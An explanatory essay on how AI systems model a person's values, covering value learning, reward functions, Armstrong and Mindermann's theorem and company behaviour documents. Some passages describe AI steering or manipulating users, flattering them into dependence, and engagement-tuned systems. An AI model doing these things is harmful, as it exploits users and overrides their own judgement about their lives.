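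People rated both informed chatbots as much more personal than the one with no information about them. But they didn't feel closer to the informed chatbots or find them more useful. They also didn't rely on them more blindly, judging by how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test at the end. After the first session, people with the informed chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than people with the uninformed one, although the gap later narrowed. The chatbot designed to use earlier conversations had none to use in that session, so its instructions to be personal may have put people off. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful over time.

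None of the study's five main questions was about whether people's relationships or lives went better. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues came closer. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it found that giving an AI system access to a person's past conversations had no effect on their social and emotional health.

Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. But people can follow advice without benefiting from it, so how often they follow a system's recommendations is a poor measure of how much good it does them.

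Likewise, if a digital twin predicted that the nurse would accept the management post, and she did, the prediction would be correct on the day she signed the contract. But whether the post was good for her would depend on the years that followed. This is so even if the actual-desire theory is true, because she might then find that the post frustrates most of what she wants.

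## How would a machine that learns values need to represent a person?

A program can predict the nurse's choices without any account of what is good for her, but a machine that acts on her behalf also needs something to determine which results it aims for. *Value learning* is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their words, choices or other evidence. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with those values. Most value learning methods use the economist's picture of a person as a set of preferences with numbers attached.

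### A number for every action

A *reward function* is similar to a utility function. It assigns a number to each action in each situation, on the assumption that the person is trying to get the largest total over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes what someone does and infers a reward function that would explain it. Chatbot developers use a related method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare two answers and mark the better one, a second program learns from these judgements to score answers, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

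Nobody always picks the option with the highest number, so these methods need a rule that allows for slips. The most common is *Boltzmann rationality*, named after a distribution in physics, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice. "Exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power of the expression in brackets. ∝ means "in proportion to", so we get the probability of one option by dividing its value by the total for all the options. β measures how closely the person's choices follow her utilities. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β rises towards infinity, she gets closer to always picking the best option.

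Suppose the day clinic has a utility of 2 for the nurse. Management is equally likely to turn out well, with a utility of 3, or badly, with a utility of −1, so its expected utility is 1.

| β | Figure for the clinic | Figure for management | Chance she picks the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e² = 7.4 | e¹ = 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | e⁶ = 403 | e³ = 20 | 95% |

A value-learning program uses the formula in reverse. If the nurse picks the clinic 73% of the time, then β multiplied by the gap between the two utilities must be about 1. She might be a fairly careful chooser with a mild preference, or a careless one with a strong preference. The difference matters a great deal if the program has to weigh her wishes against a colleague's, but hardly at all if it only has to find out which post she likes better.

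The formula also assumes that people's mistakes are random. Suppose the nurse wants to be a manager but is afraid of the exam, so she puts off registering every evening for a month. A program that allows only for random mistakes would infer that she doesn't want the job.

### One behaviour, two opposite people

To handle mistakes like the nurse's, a machine has to infer both what she wants and how her wants lead to her actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

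They call a complete specification of what someone would do in every situation her *policy*, π. A *planner*, p, is a rule that turns a reward function, R, into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases as well as her good sense. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows her policy perfectly. It then has to find the right pair of planner and reward function among all the pairs for which p(R) = π.

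Suppose the nurse always picks the clinic over management. Here are three pairs that produce this choice.

| Reward for the clinic | Reward for management | Her decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Take the clinic, whatever the rewards are |

The same behaviour fits three accounts of a person. She may get what she wants, she may want the opposite and reliably do the worst thing for herself, or she may want nothing in particular. The second account can fit everything she does, because reversing both her rewards and her decision rule leaves every choice unchanged. In fact, any reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs what she does.

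Watching her for longer wouldn't help, since the opposite pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Even a digital twin that predicted her perfectly wouldn't show whether she was getting everything she wanted or everything she hated. A machine that guessed wrongly could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half of the worst possible. Their result builds on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues.

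The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair. By this measure, the pair with everything reversed is hardly more complicated than the original, because it takes only a few extra symbols to put a minus sign in front of each part. Worse, a realistic account of a human being's values and biases is long, while a planner that simply repeats her behaviour needs little more than a description of the behaviour. So the simplest explanations include ones that nobody would accept. (This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair happened to be the shortest. Nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language.)

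They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that it can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One might be that when people sincerely regret a choice, it was probably a mistake. Recording the nurse's words doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because speaking is behaviour too, and the machine has to assume that she usually means what she says.

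Machines may still be able to learn values despite this result. Nobody believes that the nurse is systematically ruining her own life, and a designer can rule that out in one line. The difficult cases are the ones that divided the welfare economists, such as whether the pay scales on the desk distorted her judgement or reminded her of something important. Reasonable people make different assumptions about these cases, and a machine's answers will depend on whose assumptions it uses.

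Later work has mostly explored which assumptions to add. Some researchers give the machine a list of known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the list might leave out an important one. Others have the machine learn people's biases along with their preferences, which still requires some limit on what counts as a bias. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour *resource-rational* models, which treat many apparent errors as sensible ways to save time and effort. For example, the nurse might compare only two of the three posts because comparing them all is tiring. Armstrong and Mindermann had thought this approach extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't. That objection applies to explaining every bias as something that once helped people survive, but much less to assuming that thinking takes effort.

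### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

The word "values" appears throughout alignment research, but few papers explain it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and answered the same questions about each. Two annotators read every paper. The study reports how often they agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

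| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Used preferences to stand for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Relied on utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |

Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if nearly all the papers get the same answer, as they did here. Still, two annotators who read the same paper disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it defined values, so the 79% is only approximate. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at about 85%, but the 15 figures they list average about 70%. The annotators agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so we can learn little from their finding that 53% of papers treat values as fixed.

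How Smart and colleagues chose the papers also affects the result. They started from four influential papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. This sample was bound to include a lot of work on learning from preferences, and they say that utility maximisation is built into that method. So the study describes one large tradition up to 2024, and doesn't show that researchers across the field think of values this way. Within that tradition, most researchers seem to have adopted an answer to the constitutive question without discussing it.

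One reason to want more than a simple score is the complexity-of-value thesis, popular on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI. It holds that the things people value for their own sake don't reduce to any one thing, such as pleasure or survival. Its supporters cite a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc." The "etc." is a problem for a programmer, because a machine can't aim at values that nobody has listed. The story of the Outcome Pump illustrates the same danger, with a machine that throws your mother clear of the fire by blowing up the building.

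An actual-desire theorist can accept the thesis, even though Frankena's list looks like an objective list, because the thesis concerns what people in fact value. The thesis is also compatible with utility functions, because a single function can take any number of things into account. It does rule out a *short* description of what people value. Even so, a machine may not have to learn the whole description from each person. A language model has already learned from human writing that people don't want their mothers thrown into the air, so it mainly needs to learn how this nurse differs from other people.

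### Storing reasons as well as rankings

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can serve for a narrow task, but doubt it can represent a whole person. The usual reward function scores one moment at a time, so it can't represent a wish to see the same patient through from admission to discharge. It also ranks every pair of options. If the nurse can't say how much pay would make up for losing her patients, a machine that stored a range of values instead of a single number could leave the clinic and management unranked, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. People also form their preferences by applying ideas such as *kind*, *fair* or *degrading* to the options in front of them, so a machine would have to learn what those ideas mean to them.

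Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI assistant should aim to follow the norms of its role, as a good human assistant would, rather than to model each user ever more fully. They also think that everyone with a stake in those norms should help to set them. This approach handles changing preferences better than a reward function does. If the nurse prefers the clinic job after a shift but the management job when she is in the personnel office, it isn't clear what would satisfy her preferences, but it is fairly clear how a good adviser would behave. The adviser would point out the conflict, keep the nurse's confidences and not push a personal favourite. The adviser would still have to learn a lot about the nurse, since the norms of the role don't determine which post suits her. But they would limit what the adviser could do with a guess about what is good for her.

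*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machines and institutions use "thick models of value". Philosophers call "generous" a thick concept because it describes as well as evaluates, whereas "good", which only evaluates, is thin. A preference ranking is thin in a similar way because it leaves out people's reasons. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to family pressure.

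Their main example comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who represent a value as an *attentional policy*, meaning what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants might begin with slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The interview leads them to describe what they would attend to in answering her, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. In the nurse's case, "notices whether junior staff feel able to admit mistakes" might replace "wants to be a manager". That would help an adviser assess posts that nobody has offered the nurse yet.

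Somebody has to decide what counts as a value in order to keep out passing fads, addictions and mere means such as wealth. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but not what people say with them. The comparison is only partly convincing. "Being rich is what I live for" is a grammatical sentence, but a system that classed money as a mere means would correct a person who said it before recording her answer. Edelman and colleagues could reply that everyone filters. Economists who set aside choices made under addiction, for instance, also rely on a view about what matters. That is true, and a good reason to state the filter openly, where people can object to it. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

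### People who change, and lives that go well

A machine's record of a person's values can go out of date, and the machine may have helped to change those values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and broad values such as security or benevolence. All four can change, and people form them partly by dealing with the tools and people around them. For example, after a difficult choice, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. So if an assistant nudges the nurse towards management and she accepts, her later satisfaction may be partly an effect of the nudge.

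Kanwal and Tran would therefore have a system track how each layer changes over time and how much the system itself contributes. They want the changes to be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, involve no manipulation, and be ones the person would endorse on reflection. These are sensible tests, but the nurse who spent a year in a convent and the one who spent it among hospital executives might both pass them. So the tests can rule out a bad influence, but they can't determine which of two good ones an assistant should exert.

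In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people's lives go well, not just avoid harm. They say a system should be able to reason about well-being as a set of different goods with trade-offs between them. This resembles an objective list, except that they want people to write their own versions. They distinguish guidance someone has consented to, as when she asks a system to hold her to her long-term goals, from goals a developer imposes on her.

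Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose more specifically that companies offer an optional mode that they train and judge by its long-term effects, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with her, or a coach who challenges her, and she could always overrule it. The mode is meant to correct a bias towards pleasing people, which arises because training on which answer someone likes better rewards whatever pleases immediately. They cite a 2026 study in which flattering models made people more dependent on the models and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

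Long-term effects are hard to train on. If the nurse regrets the post a year later, a developer would have to work out which of hundreds of conversations contributed, and how she would have felt in the job she turned down. Regret is also an imperfect measure, because someone who has adjusted her wants to fit her circumstances may regret nothing. But she knows more about what she chose after a year than she did when she rated the conversation, so regret is probably better evidence than the rating of how her life is going.

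Here is what each approach might store about the nurse.

| Approach | What the system would store |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Clinic 2, management 1 |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Several values that she doesn't always trade off, and the norms of a good careers adviser |
| Edelman and colleagues | What she attends to in hard choices, and why it matters to her |
| Kanwal and Tran | Her wants, goals, sense of herself and values over time, and the system's influence on each |
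| Laukkonen and colleagues | Her own account of a good life, and the guidance she has agreed to |
| Anderson and colleagues | The role she has chosen for the assistant, her progress, and any regrets |

### The case for knowing less

A program that draws up the ward's rota needs data on which shifts the nurse would swap for which, but not on what makes her life go well. She can probably rank the shifts on a single scale. In a task this narrow, designers can supply the missing assumptions, such as that nobody wants to be on two wards at once. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that current methods can do well on many clearly specified problems.

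For anything outside the rota, the program can ask her and leave the decision to her. This uses everything she knows about herself without anyone having to record it. But her answer may depend on how the program words the question, and an assistant that asked about every small step would be useless. Edelman and colleagues add that there are endless possible questions, so the asker needs some idea of what people value to choose good ones. To find out whether the nurse cares about integrity, the program would have to ask about cases where honesty would put her at a disadvantage. Still, picking a good question takes much less knowledge than predicting the answer.

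A *personalised preference model* stores more than this, but far less than a full account of the person. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers now train chatbots for an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of people like blunt answers and 40% like careful ones, the chatbot learns to be blunt with everyone. A personalised system might keep a record of someone's past conversations, a few stated preferences, or a list of numbers that places her near people with similar tastes.

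Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others on a benchmark designed to test personalisation. But in the PRISM conversations, personal information barely improved predictions of which answer someone would rate higher. The gains evidently depend on the task and on how much the system knows about each user. Both results concern how well a system's output suits someone, and a system can give the nurse the kind of answer she likes while encouraging her to take a job that will make her miserable.

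Much of the case for simple models comes from the dangers of detailed ones. A system with a detailed model of what is good for the nurse might start steering her towards it. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that designers can build in their own values without saying so and then justify the steering as kindness. Manipulation is a more serious worry. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining it as pushing people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. On that definition, a machine that had solved their problem of distinguishing what the nurse wants from the mistakes she makes would also have a list of the situations in which she is easiest to exploit. An honest adviser could use the same knowledge to protect her, for example by not discussing salaries when she is tired.

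The most detailed models of a person would also require the most surveillance. To track four layers of someone's preferences over several years, a system would have to record much of what she says and does, and her employer, an insurer or a thief might obtain that record. A nurse who knew that the hospital could see her record might also stop speaking frankly, which would make the model less accurate.

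But a simple model of a person can still be unsafe. Edelman and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems that are tuned to keep people on a site, which leaves them scrolling compulsively. Such a system needs little more than a record of what holds someone's attention. How much a machine stores seems to matter less than what it is tuned to do, who controls it, and whether the person can see and correct what it has recorded.

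### What the companies have written down

The makers of the most widely used chatbots have published documents that describe how they want their models to treat people. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, calls its *Model Spec* a formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means understanding what people intend and value instead of following their words literally. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

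So the Model Spec starts from stated preferences and uses other information to interpret them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example similar to the nurse's case. When someone wants help comparing job offers, the model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it has to show her these assumptions and let her correct them. In another example, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in his email mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore it or tell the restaurant without asking.

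The document also cautions against inferring what people want from what they are like. If a user has said that he is a committed Democrat, the model shouldn't slant its account of a court decision to suit him, because he hasn't asked for that.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage where OpenAI comes closest to the philosophical dispute. OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations the user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. A full-information theorist could accept this rule. Even if the nurse's informed wants settle what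 is good for her, the model has only a guess about them, and she is entitled to decide whether to act on it.

A person's later wishes can conflict with his earlier ones. Suppose someone tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with him first, but order the cake if he says he wants it despite his earlier instruction. thezvi would let people bind their later selves more firmly. A person who knows his own weaknesses has good reason to want that option, though it would be risky to offer it for anything he couldn't undo.

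*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, gives well-being a more explicit place. It lists five things for the model to attend to when it helps someone.

1. *Immediate desires*: what the person is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally.
2. *Final goals*: the purpose behind the request.
3. *Background desiderata*: standards that the person takes for granted and might not think to mention.
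4. *Autonomy*: the person's right to make decisions about their own life.
5. *Well-being*: their long-term flourishing, and not just their immediate interests.

The first three are about what the person wants, including the unstated conditions that make wishes hard to specify. The fifth allows that getting what she wants may not be good for her. Anthropic doesn't say what flourishing consists in, and it doesn't want the model to impose its own view. It relies partly on reflection, allowing people to depend on Claude in ways they would endorse if they thought about it. It also relies on what it calls humanity's accumulated wisdom that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are harmful, and that honesty and support for someone's growth are forms of care. This resembles Tiberius's advice to start from what nearly everyone values. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should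 ask.

The person's words determine most of what each company's model does, her history fills some of the gaps, and the company's general norms limit the rest. Neither company asks its model to hold a complete theory of the person. This approach is fairly close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, except that a company writes the norms, and the other people affected by those norms have much less say in them. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

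Edelman and colleagues think such documents are too loose to rely on. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. They wrote before OpenAI's October revision added more guidance on context, but thezvi complains that many of the new examples are too easy to show what the model should do in hard cases. Asking the user helps when she is there to answer and the step is small. It helps less when a model works alone for hours and makes hundreds of choices that nobody reviews, which is also when its unstated assumptions about her matter most.

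Suppose the nurse has told the assistant for months how much she loves her patients, and then asks it for a letter accepting the management post. Under either document, the assistant could mention this and ask whether she has thought about it. If she says she has, it should write the letter, even if it predicts that she will be unhappy. This approach works less well for someone who has learned to want only what her life already allows. She might ask only for help getting through another week in a job that is wearing her out, and an assistant that took her instructions as the clearest sign of what she values would help her do that. Anthropic's concern for long-term flourishing gives Claude more reason to ask whether she has considered leaving, though acting on that concern also makes it easier for Claude to misjudge her.
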